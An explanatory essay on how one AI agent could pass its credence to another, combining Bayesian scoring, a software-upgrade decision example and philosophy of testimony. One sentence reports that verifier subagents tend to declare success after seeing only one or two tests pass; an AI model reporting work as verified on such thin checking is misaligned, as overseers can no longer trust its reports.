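# What it would mean for one AI agent to transmit its credence to another

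## What is a credence, and what is a handoff between AI agents?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 means certainty that the claim is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and most opinions about the world fall in between. The notion belongs to Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly people should believe claims and how much they should revise those beliefs when they get new evidence.

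How to transmit a credence has become a practical question in the design of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps, runs software tools and acts on the results. Developers often divide a job among several agents, which pass their results along, mostly as text. In a handoff, one agent (the sender) passes an intermediate result to another (the receiver), which then reasons or acts on it. The right next step for the receiver often depends on whether the sender was nearly sure of its result or close to guessing.

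### Credence, odds and evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces credences through everyday percentages. Someone who is 80 percent confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. When exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, an agent's credences in them should never be negative and should add up to 1. An agent with credence 0.8 that a software upgrade is compatible with a company's system should therefore have credence 0.2 that it is not.

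A credence is useful because it is linked to action. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, a person with credence 0.8 in a claim can reasonably pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. A person who bets this way on credences that break the adding-up rule can lose money whatever happens. With credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, they would pay $75 and $30 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out $100, and would lose $5 either way. The link is loose in people, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a well-priced bet they are very confident of winning. Still, it is the main reason to want another agent's credence, because the receiver has a decision to make and can use the number to weigh the risk.

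Odds are the same information in another form. The odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its denial, so 0.5 is 1 to 1, 0.8 is 4 to 1 and 0.9 is 9 to 1. They make the effect of evidence easy to compute. The prior is one's credence before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is one's credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence itself: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, connects them:

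posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the upgrade is compatible. It runs a test suite that 80 percent of compatible upgrades and 20 percent of incompatible ones pass. If the upgrade passes, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent that started at 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) would reach only 0.5 after the same result.

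Another person's credence can serve as evidence in the same way as a test result, as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) describe in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. Someone who learns that a colleague has credence 0.8 asks how much more probable that credence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies as before. They consider this method correct for anyone who has the necessary likelihoods but unrealistic for most people, because it requires an opinion in advance about every credence the colleague might turn out to have.

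### Telling good credences from bad ones

A single outcome can hardly show that a credence was wrong. If the upgrade fails, that is still consistent with a credence of 0.8 that it would succeed. Credences can only be assessed over many claims, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the usual measures all need a confidence number for each claim and a verdict on whether the claim was right.

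An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Under the definition *CALIBER* (2026) uses, claims with confidence p are right with probability p, so about 70 of 100 claims at 0.7 should be true. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, one sorts the claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. If an agent is right on 70 of 100 claims at 0.9 and on 60 of 100 claims at 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1.

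The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. For example, an agent that is right eight times in ten averages 0.16 by answering 0.8 every time, and 0.20 by answering 1.

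AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The "receiver" in the name was originally a radar set, not a receiving agent. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and the wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.3, the bet wins in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

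Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. An agent that gives 0.7 to every claim, and is right 70 percent of the time, has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. An agent that adds 0.15 to each of its confidences keeps its AUROC, since the order has not changed, but it reports 0.95 for a claim that deserves 0.8. Overconfidence is more dangerous for a receiver that compares the number with a fixed threshold, because it can lead the receiver to take risks it would otherwise decline, which the first agent's numbers would never do.

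### How agents pass work on

Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* concentrates on one common arrangement, in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task and starts subagents to do the parts. Each subagent works in its own context (the text a model processes as it produces its next words), largely to keep that text short. In one example, a customer-support agent needs information about an order. A subagent reads the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the support agent receives only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens.

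According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, an ordinary subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation and receives only a written prompt from the orchestrator. The orchestrator then receives only the subagent's final message, not what the subagent read or tried, and may summarize that message in its own reply. So if a doubt arises at the tenth file, the user will see it only if the subagent includes it in the final message and the orchestrator keeps it in its reply.

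Much of what agents exchange consists of tool calls and structured fields rather than prose. A tool call is a command that gives the name of a function and the values to run it with. A structured field is a labelled slot for a fixed kind of content. Anthropic's guide includes a verifier, a subagent that tests another agent's code and returns one field for pass or fail and another for a list of issues. According to the guide, verifiers tend to declare success after seeing only one or two tests pass. The pass-or-fail field doesn't show whether the verifier ran two tests or the whole suite.

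Some handoffs carry much more. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, not those where a manager agent calls specialists as tools and keeps control of the reply. (Both count as handoffs in the wider sense used here.) When a specialist takes over in OpenAI's kit, it receives the entire conversation history by default, so it can examine the sender's evidence for itself. But the history records what the sender read and wrote, so it includes how sure the sender was only if the sender wrote that down.

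The receiving agent sees less when the handoff is between companies. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that is now an open standard, lets agents from different makers delegate tasks to each other. It assumes that agents are opaque, with no access to each other's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). A task is always in one of nine states, such as working, completed, failed or rejected, but none of them marks a completed task whose result is doubtful. However, messages may contain structured data, so a developer can include a confidence number.

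When one agent hands work to another, it usually doesn't pass on its doubt. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the form of what agents exchange. A tool needs one set of values, a search needs one query, and each field in a form needs one entry. The sender may have been undecided between several candidates, but it passes on only the one it chose, so a near-tie can produce exactly the same tool call as a confident decision. The receiver may later notice that a retrieved passage is thin or that a tool's output looks odd, but it is then making a new estimate of the risk from what it can see, without access to the sender's estimate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call it "confidence laundering" when a shaky decision arrives in a clean, valid format and earns more trust than it should.

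There are exceptions. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on systems built from large language models (LLMs), describes debate systems in which agents attach a confidence value to each contribution so that the other agents can decide how much weight to give it. The survey also describes a trade-off that any such scheme faces. A single score is easy to pass from one component to the next but carries little information about what it covers or depends on. A richer description, such as a range of probabilities, keeps more of this information but is harder for the next component to use.

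### The upgrade example

Agent A checks whether a software upgrade is compatible with the system that a company runs, and finishes with credence 0.8 that it is. Agent B must then deploy the upgrade at once or test it first. Testing costs 1 and, to keep things simple, always reveals the truth, so B never deploys a bad upgrade after a test. A failed upgrade costs 10. If p is B's credence that the upgrade is compatible, then:

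expected loss from deploying at once = 10 × (1 − p)

expected loss from testing first = 1

The two are equal when p is 0.9. B should deploy at once only above that figure.

| Credence that the upgrade is compatible | Expected loss if B deploys | Expected loss if B tests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | Test |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 | Deploy |

Now suppose A sends the message "it is compatible". B takes this as settled, so its credence goes to 1 or very near it, and it deploys. On A's credence, the upgrade still has a one in five chance of failing, so the expected loss is 2. Suppose instead that A sends "0.8", and both agents understand this to be A's credence that the upgrade is compatible. If B adopts that credence, it falls short of 0.9, so B tests, for a loss of 1. The plain statement therefore doubles the expected loss, even though A thought it was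 probably true.

Learning to discount A's messages would help B less than one might expect. Suppose A's credences are well calibrated, and that half of its "it is compatible" messages come from a credence of 0.8 and half from a credence of 0.99. If B knows this record, it should respond to every such message with a credence of 0.895, the average of the two. That is just under the threshold, so B tests every upgrade, at a cost of 1 each time. If A sent the credences themselves, B would test only the 0.8 upgrades and deploy the others, at an average expected cost of 0.55. The record tells B how reliable A's messages are overall, but B has to decide about one upgrade at a time. Easwaran and colleagues point out that a witness's reliability is not in general the same as the witness's degree of belief in the claim at hand.

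The number "0.8" is also text, even though it looks like the better message. A language model produces those characters the same way it produces "it is compatible", one token after another, and B receives them as another claim it can believe or doubt, this time about A. A's credence, if a language model has such a thing, is a state of A. The arithmetic above worked only because B treated the report as if it were that state. This leaves open whether A's message can carry its uncertainty to B or only describe it.

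## What would count as passing a credence on?

Three things could count as agent A passing its credence to agent B. The first is matching, in which B ends up with the same credence as A. The second is disclosure, in which B learns what A's credence is, however B then uses that information. The third is evidence transfer, in which B ends up with the credence it would have reached by examining A's evidence itself. These often occur together, but a message can achieve any one without the other two.

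### One message, three results

Suppose A reached its credence of 0.8 in the upgrade example by starting at 0.5 and then seeing the upgrade pass a test suite with a likelihood ratio of 4. B has not seen the tests, but it has read reports from other companies that installed the same upgrade. Depending on those reports, B might start at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. B should update on A's evidence by multiplying its own prior odds by 4.

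| B's credence before the message | After matching | After evidence transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

In the bottom row, the difference changes what B should do. If B matches A's credence, it falls short of the 0.9 threshold and tests, for a loss of 1, although the agents' combined evidence would justify deploying at an expected loss of about 0.6. In the top row, matching makes B too confident because B then ignores the bad reports from other companies. The two results agree only when B's starting credence is the same as A's.

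Disclosure has no column because it doesn't determine what B believes. B can learn for certain that A's credence is 0.8 and still keep its own at 0.2, because A's past numbers were worthless. B can also arrive at 0.8 without disclosure. If A sends "it is compatible", and B knows that such messages are right 80 percent of the time, B may adopt 0.8 even though A's credence about this particular upgrade is 0.99.

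Knowing A's credence is also different from having A's evidence. A could be at 0.8 because it started at 0.5 and saw the tests pass, or because it started at 0.8 and ran no tests. B should multiply its odds by 4 in the first case and leave them unchanged in the second, but A's credence is 0.8 in both. If A sends the test log instead, B has the evidence but can't work out A's credence from it without knowing A's starting credence.

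### Transmission views

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question, whether knowledge passes from one person to another through testimony. Testimony here covers any case of learning something by being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* splits the idea behind transmission views, that testimony does pass knowledge on, into two claims. The first is that if the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no good reason for doubt, then the hearer knows it too. The second is that a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Supporters often compare testimony with memory, which preserves knowledge but, on their view, doesn't create it.

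Elizabeth Fricker, one defender, describes telling as the standard way of letting someone else know what one already knows. Michael Welbourne made the stronger claim that knowledge passes whenever the hearer believes a speaker who has it. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, points out that Welbourne then retreats from this claim. For example, someone in a competition to guess the weight of a cake may say "It's 5 lb 4 oz". The guess may be right, but a listener who believes it on that basis has misunderstood the game. Believing the speaker is the right response only when the speaker is trying to pass on knowledge.

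Greco's account starts from groups that cooperate on tasks requiring information, such as research teams, companies and families. Such a group needs strict standards for letting information in, but looser ones are enough for passing it between members. Greco compares a military base, where getting through the gate is harder than moving around inside. A mother who tells her three-year-old that there is milk in the refrigerator is passing information within the family. A used-car salesman who tells a customer that a car has never been in an accident is offering information from outside, and the customer has to check it even if the salesman knows it is true. For Greco, only the mother transmits knowledge in the special sense that transmission theorists care about.

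A team of AI agents looks much like one of Greco's groups, whether or not programs are the kind of agent Greco has in mind. When an orchestrator accepts a subagent's final message without checking it, it treats the message as information already inside the group. That is reasonable if something checked the information when it entered. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common agent frameworks skip this check, blurring the line between what a system observed and what a model generated, and so treat statements as knowledge when nothing connects their justification to the facts.

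Greco's account also fits credences poorly, because it is about knowledge, which either gets through the gate or doesn't. An agent with credence 0.8 that the upgrade is compatible probably doesn't know that it is, so it has no such knowledge to pass on, but its credence could still be useful to B.

The inheritance view comes closer to evidence transfer. On this view, whatever evidence justifies the speaker's belief also justifies the hearer's. If a friend at a taco truck tells you it is busy, your belief rests on what the friend sees of the queue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample with two detectives. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph alone committed a theft, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them, but if you had inherited both sets of evidence, they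 would conflict, and together they would not support "exactly one". An orchestrator could face the same problem if two subagents each reported exactly one faulty file but had different files in mind. Because the reports agree, the orchestrator would become more confident in a conclusion that the combined evidence undermines.

### What the hearer may do

In *Lost in Transmission*, Peet and Pitcovski test transmission views by asking how the hearer may act. In their example, doctors have narrowed a patient's illness down to two conditions, one treated by amputating an arm and the other by amputating a leg. Without the right treatment within a month, the patient will lose all four limbs. The first doctor says the patient has the condition that requires amputating the arm. The patient would lose nothing by consulting a second doctor in the next room, and it would be irrational to go to surgery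 without hearing that doctor's opinion.

Peet and Pitcovski then add that the first doctor has spent a year on the case, run every possible test and read every relevant article. The patient's father, a mob boss, will kill any doctor who recommends the wrong treatment, so she has even more to lose than the patient. Her evidence is so strong that she can still recommend a treatment without consulting her colleague. If the patient acquired the doctor's justification by believing her, the patient could go straight to surgery too. But the patient still ought to consult the colleague next door, because the patient knows nothing about the doctor's year of work. Peet and Pitcovski conclude that the doctor's justification did not pass to the patient.

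They consider several replies. One is that only part of the doctor's justification passes, namely the part without which she wouldn't have spoken. They answer with a case in which she would have kept quiet if any piece of her evidence had been missing. Another is that the second opinion is itself a reason for doubt, but they point out that it is available to the doctor as well, and her evidence outweighs it. A third is that the patient is in fact permitted to have the surgery at once and just doesn't know it. They answer that if a companion chose the surgery on one doctor's word, the patient could rightly blame the companion for recklessness.

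The argument counts against the idea that a bare statement passes on the speaker's full justification. It depends, as they note, on the patient not knowing how much evidence the doctor has. The upgrade example is similar. If A has credence 0.99, it would be right to deploy without a test, but if B knows A's record and hears only "it is compatible", B should test. If A sends 0.99 and B has good reason to rely on A's numbers, B can also deploy without a test. The better the message describes the sender's position, the smaller the difference between what the sender and the receiver can justifiably do.

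### The speaker's words and the speaker's mind

Jennifer Lackey denies that the speaker must have the knowledge. In her best-known example, a creationist teacher, Stella, has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She still teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this although their teacher doesn't. She concludes that a hearer learns from the speaker's words rather than the speaker's beliefs, a position known as the statement view.

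Suppose Stella's credence in the claim is 0.05 and the pupils' credence rises to nearly 1. Matching has failed completely. Disclosure has failed too, since the pupils now have a false belief about what Stella thinks. Yet their credence in the claim is roughly what they would have reached from the evidence in the textbooks.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Robert Audi doubts that Stella's pupils know anything, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it. Another objection is that the real testifier is the school board, which does know the lesson, and Stella is only a conduit. A variation by Peter Graham makes this objection harder to sustain, because nobody further up the chain has the knowledge. In it, a creationist teacher on a field trip finds a fossil in a place where nobody had known that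 dinosaurs lived, and tells the class, without believing it, that they did.

Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, agree with Lackey that the pupils can come to know, but argue that what the teacher thinks still matters. They argue that testimony normally works because it reveals something about what the speaker thinks. Stella's pupils believe her because they wrongly assume that she is telling them her opinion. If they found out what she really thought, her words would no longer convince them, unless they also believed that she reports the science reliably whatever she thinks of it.

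The exception could well apply to AI agents. B might have no opinion about what A believes and rely on A's text because text of that kind has been right in the past. B then has a usable credence, but it is based on A's record rather than A's opinion about this case.

Another of Lackey's examples more closely resembles a handoff. An eye doctor tells Persia that the drops she has just received will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the parking lot and later tells her friend Fred about it. The drops did not affect her vision. Lackey holds that Fred, who never hears about the drops, knows that there was a badger, although Persia's belief was unjustified. But Fred would have believed her just as firmly if the drops had blurred her vision. He is better off without the warning only because it was wrong, and he can't tell from Persia's message whether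 her vision was reliable.

### Why the receiver's prior matters

Transmission views and the statement view focus on what the speaker supplies. Jäger and Shackel argue that the hearer's prior opinion matters as much. They assume that knowing something requires a credence at or above some threshold, such as 4/5. If a speaker's knowledge were both necessary and sufficient for the hearer's, the hearer's resulting credence would meet the threshold if and only if the speaker's did. They call this the parity requirement, and they show that a hearer who follows Bayes' rule will often violate it.

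Let b be the hearer's prior odds against the claim, so that b is 1 for an undecided hearer and 5 for one who thinks the claim five times as likely to be false as true. Let x be the probability that the speaker would assert the claim if it were false, divided by the probability that the speaker would assert it if it were true. This is the likelihood ratio upside down. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior = 1 / (1 + bx)

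To get a value for x, Jäger and Shackel use the speaker's credence, q. A speaker with a credence of 3/4, they reason, implicitly gives themselves a 3/4 chance of being right. A hearer who treats the speaker as an authority takes roughly the same view. So the speaker would assert the claim with probability q if it were true and 1 − q if it were false, which makes x equal to (1 − q)/q, and

posterior = q / (q + b − qb)

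For a single claim, this is the same as Upco, a rule that combines credences by multiplying probabilities. The posterior equals q only if the hearer was undecided (b = 1) or the speaker is completely certain (q = 0 or q = 1).

The formula yields a counterexample to each half of the transmission view. Take the threshold of 4/5 and a doubtful hearer with b = 5, whose prior credence is 1/6. This hearer reaches 4/5 only if x is at most 1/20, which requires a speaker's credence of at least 20/21, or about 0.95. A speaker at 0.9 is well above the threshold and may know the claim, but the hearer will reach only about 0.64. A hearer can have such doubts without any specific counterevidence. Jäger and Shackel mention people who find it improbable that glass is mostly empty space, simply because it seems solid.

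In the other example, the speaker has a credence of 3/5 and the hearer has b = 3/8, which corresponds to a prior credence of 8/11, or about 0.73. Both credences are below the threshold. After the testimony, the hearer's credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.375 − 0.225) = 4/5. If the other conditions for knowledge are met, the hearer has come to know something through the testimony of a speaker who didn't know it.

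The weak point is that Jäger and Shackel treat the speaker's credence as if it were the speaker's reliability. A credence of 0.8 is about the claim, whereas x depends on how differently the speaker would behave if the claim were false. Suppose that 80 percent of a vendor's upgrades are compatible, and that A knows this, runs no tests and reports 0.8 every time. A is perfectly calibrated, but it would send the same report about a bad upgrade as about a good one, so the report is no evidence either way. The true value of x is therefore 1, but the formula sets it at 1/4. If B also started at 0.8 because of the same vendor record, using the formula would make it count that record twice. Its credence would rise to 0.94, and it would deploy when it should test.

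Jäger and Shackel accept that their assumption can fail, for instance when the speaker is biased. They need it to hold only in some ordinary cases, since a few counterexamples are enough to refute a general principle. Their main conclusion is also more secure than their numbers, because for any fixed value of x above 0, hearers who start with different credences end with different credences after the same testimony. A hearer can still simply adopt the speaker's credence if it has good reason to think that the speaker has already taken account of everything the hearer knows. A subagent that has seen only a written prompt will seldom have good reason to think this of its orchestrator.

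Matching is therefore a poor test of whether a credence was transmitted, because a receiver can understand the sender's message perfectly, respond to it correctly and still end up with a different credence. Disclosure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "transmitting a credence", though evidence transfer comes closer to giving the receiver what it needs for its decision.

### Can an AI system testify?

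All of these accounts assume a speaker who can testify. This is a demanding condition on assurance views, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, because a speaker who tells someone something guarantees that it is true and invites the hearer's trust, rather than merely supplying evidence. Hinchman's definition requires the speaker to intend that the hearer gain a reason to believe the claim by recognizing that intention. Nobody can give an assurance by accident, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that someone was in an ice cream shop whatever they intended.

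A message of "0.8" would be an odd kind of assurance even from a person. The speaker would vouch at most that 0.8 is their credence, or the credence the evidence supports, without guaranteeing that the upgrade is compatible.

Most philosophers who have written about testimony exclude machines from it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to the common assumptions that a testifier must have intentions, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone a hearer can trust and not merely rely on. Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers have a sound basis for believing them.

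In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think that a language model trained further for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, sanctioning requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer's credibility has consequences, but it still makes no assertions because it has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm.

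Sparrow and Flenady (2025) also make responsibility central in *The Testimony Gap*. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as a commitment that the speaker must be ready to defend with reasons and to act on. They argue that since nobody can hold a machine responsible, its outputs don't count as testimony and justify a belief only when a human vouches for them. They compare the outputs to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "that is red" in front of red things. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of conversation. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the hearer, which is a form of respect, and the hearer owes respect in return. Almotahari argues that we owe no such respect to current language models, so they can't be cooperative speakers or assert anything.

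The replies mostly appeal to how similar the two cases are for the hearer. Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words through the same loudspeaker, given that passengers learn from both in the same way. Christopher Green makes a similar point about a computer-generated call from a credit card company. Green sees no use for a separate category if the resulting belief has the same content and standing as one acquired from a human caller and comes from the same ability in the hearer. Almotahari answers that passengers may learn from the computer the way people learn from a reliable clock, rather than the way they learn from each other.

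Others take positions in between. Philip Nickel suggests that responsibility for what a machine says lies with people or companies, or with nobody, much as a father is responsible for what his eight-year-old says when he sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne object that with chatbots, often nobody clearly fills the father's role, and *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also denies that proxies can solve the problem. Williams and Bayne instead propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an early form of assertion. Advanced chatbots, unlike clocks, defend and explain their claims and withdraw them when shown to be wrong. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, but that users who treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe can still gain knowledge from them.

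Freiman proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for outputs that state something, reach the hearer with no other human directly involved, and seem to the hearer like a human's. The last condition does not obviously apply when the hearer is also a program. Hinchman's definition is similarly hard to apply, because it requires the hearer to recognize the speaker's intentions. Critics of assurance views object that this requirement excludes young children, who plainly learn from their parents.

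For handoffs, the most useful objection to assurance views is Lackey's eavesdropper case. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Only you received an assurance. But if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, and is as good a judge of what people say, her belief seems exactly as well supported as yours. B can be in Evelyn's position. It needs A's messages to vary with the facts in a way it can estimate, so a thermometer that recalibrates after complaints would serve it very well. Even Brandom allows that one can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby.

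The responsibility central to assurance views moves to people. Sanford Goldberg observes that even when a speaker takes responsibility for a claim, the hearer is still responsible for choosing a suitable speaker, as a client is for choosing a lawyer. An AI receiver usually doesn't choose its sender, because a developer has connected the two. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, vouching for a machine doesn't always require fully explaining how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable. For an agent that reports credences, that means checking its calibration and whether its credences change when the evidence changes.

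## What does "probably" or "70 percent" tell the receiver?

Agent A, having checked an upgrade, might send agent B the message "It is 70 percent likely that the upgrade is compatible". Philosophers of language disagree about what a speaker does with a sentence like this. Their accounts differ on whether B contradicts A if B's own credence is 0.2, and on whether a third agent, C, can honestly pass the sentence on without sharing A's credence.

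### Describing a mind or describing the world

On the simplest account, A reports its own state, as if it had written "My credence is 0.7". B can accept the report as true and still keep its own credence at 0.2. C can't relay the report by repeating that sentence word for word, because "my" would then refer to C.

This doesn't fit the way people argue. Someone who answers "No it isn't, I've just watched it crash" is disagreeing about the upgrade, without accusing A of misdescribing its own opinion. *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary* (Moss 2015) quotes Jonathan Bennett making a similar point about conditionals, that the speaker wants to convince the hearer of a probability, not of the fact that it is her probability.

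It is hard to read A as describing an objective probability, one that doesn't depend on anybody's evidence. The upgrade already is or isn't compatible, so the objective probability that it's compatible is presumably 1 or 0, and A knows this. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) gives a cleaner example. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. After the first toss, the objective probability of heads on the second is 0 or 1, but anyone who hasn't seen the result would be right to say that the probability of heads is ½.

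That ½ is an evidential probability, a measure of how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. If A's sentence is about evidential probability, it has to be clear whose evidence counts. Moss describes Eric, who has seen his son Liem wearing green on 500 of the last 800 days and says that Liem is almost certainly likely to be wearing green today. You have just seen Liem in red, so you reply that this is false. If Eric was talking about his own evidence, your reply is mistaken, because his evidence supports what he said. If he was talking about evidence that includes yours, he was not entitled to say it. The same dilemma arises whenever B has seen something that A has not.

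### Asserting a credence

Moss's solution is to treat the sentence's content as a set of probability functions rather than a fact of any of these kinds. A probability function is any assignment of probabilities that obeys the adding-up rules. Here the set, which Moss calls a probabilistic content, contains every function that gives the claim 0.7. For "the upgrade is probably compatible", it contains every function that gives the claim more than 0.5. A believes such a content when A's credences belong to the set, and A needs no further belief about itself or its evidence.

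In *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, Daniel Greco uses a set of probability functions to represent what the parties to a conversation jointly accept. When they accept "it will probably rain", they keep only the functions that make rain probable.

A and B then straightforwardly disagree, because no probability function gives the upgrade both 0.7 and 0.2, so they can't both be right. If a relay with a credence of 0.4 repeats A's sentence, it asserts something it doesn't believe, as Lackey's creationist teacher does. It could honestly say "A puts it at 70 percent", which is an ordinary statement about A.

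Moss's account also gives a clear sense in which a sentence can carry a credence, because A believes, A asserts and B comes to believe the same content. But B believes that content only if B's own credence becomes 0.7, matching A's. A receiver with its own evidence often has good reason not to match. In that case, B can learn what it needs from A's message and still be right to reject the sentence.

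Moss (2018) argues for the account at book length, and gives one of the arguments in an interview with Richard Marshall. Suppose you decide to give your friend Jones flowers instead of cigarettes for her birthday, because you think she probably likes flowers and probably doesn't smoke. You are reasoning with credences, since credences should guide your choice. Moss says that if you can think these thoughts, it would be arbitrary to hold that you can't say them aloud.

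Moss's more radical claim is that a credence can be knowledge. *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane 2019) illustrates this with a rodeo where 60 percent of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. The organizers can justifiably have a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, who was in the audience, climbed it. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to find against Elwood on this basis. Moss argues that the organizers don't know that he is 0.6 likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic. A sender whose 0.7 comes only from a vendor's general success rate might likewise have a justified credence that isn't knowledge.

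*Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* (Pavese 2020) notes that one could accept this claim about knowledge without accepting Moss's theory of content, or the reverse. A person could know something by being confident of it to the right degree, even if what they are confident of is an ordinary claim.

### Can a credence be true?

Knowledge has to be true, and it is hard to see what would make a credence of 0.7 true. Easwaran (2018), reviewing *Probabilistic Knowledge*, calls this the biggest worry about Moss's view. Moss replies that "it is true that the upgrade is 70 percent likely to be compatible" means no more than "the upgrade is 70 percent likely to be compatible".

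Critics can argue that such a sentence is never true. The upgrade is either compatible or not. If it is compatible, it certainly is, so it isn't 70 percent likely to be. If it isn't compatible, it isn't 70 percent likely to be either. Moss answers that the argument confuses two kinds of certainty. A is certain that the upgrade is either compatible or incompatible, but the argument works only if A is certain which it is.

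MacFarlane accepts this reply but thinks a problem remains. Suppose A knows that the upgrade is 70 percent likely to be compatible, and is about to run a test that will settle whether it is. A can expect to believe soon, on excellent grounds, that the upgrade is not 70 percent likely to be compatible. But if A's present opinion is knowledge, it is true, so A must regard its future opinion as false. After the test, A must say that it didn't know before. MacFarlane avoids this by making the truth of such opinions relative to the information of whoever is assessing them, which Moss declines to do.

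*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critique, denies that credences are true or false. It treats "0.1 likely" as a forecast, which can only be more or less accurate. In an example that Moss adapts from Andy Egan, a criminal in Paris says it is unlikely that James Bond is in London, and an eavesdropper in London objects, "No it's not". The critique points out that this reply sounds wrong if the criminal instead says "0.1 likely", because that forecast allows that Bond might be there. A logarithmic score can still measure the forecast's accuracy, with a penalty of about 3.3 bits if Bond is in London and 0.15 bits if he isn't.

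The linguistic evidence is weaker than the critique suggests, because "No, it's far more likely than that" sounds fine. But scoring is closer to what B can do with A's messages, since B can check whether A's forecasts were accurate over a few hundred upgrades but not whether a single 0.7 was true.

### Credences as beliefs about probability

Buchanan and Dogramaci agree with Moss that people can believe exactly what they assert when they say "probably", but they give the sentence a more ordinary content. On the traditional Bayesian view, a credence of 0.7 that the upgrade is compatible is a belief of a certain strength, and its content is just that the upgrade is compatible. Buchanan and Dogramaci make the number part of the content, so that to have the credence is to believe, in the ordinary way, that the evidential probability of the upgrade being compatible is 0.7.

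They argue for this from the nature of telling. Someone who says that rain is very likely doesn't assert more strongly than someone who says that rain is unlikely. Assertion has no degrees, so the degree must be part of what the speaker says. And if you tell someone that rain is likely and they trust you, they can truthfully report that they believe what you said. On the traditional view, they would instead believe, with a certain strength, that it will rain.

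MacFarlane's idea is that each person should assess claims like "probably" or "70 percent" by their own current evidence. A belief can depend on something without being about it. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, and only one of them is right, though neither has ever thought about time zones. Similarly, A's belief depends on evidence but isn't about A's evidence. If B knows that the upgrade crashed elsewhere, B should judge A's "70 percent" false, even if A reasoned perfectly from the evidence it had. C should not repeat the sentence as its own if C's evidence supports a different figure.

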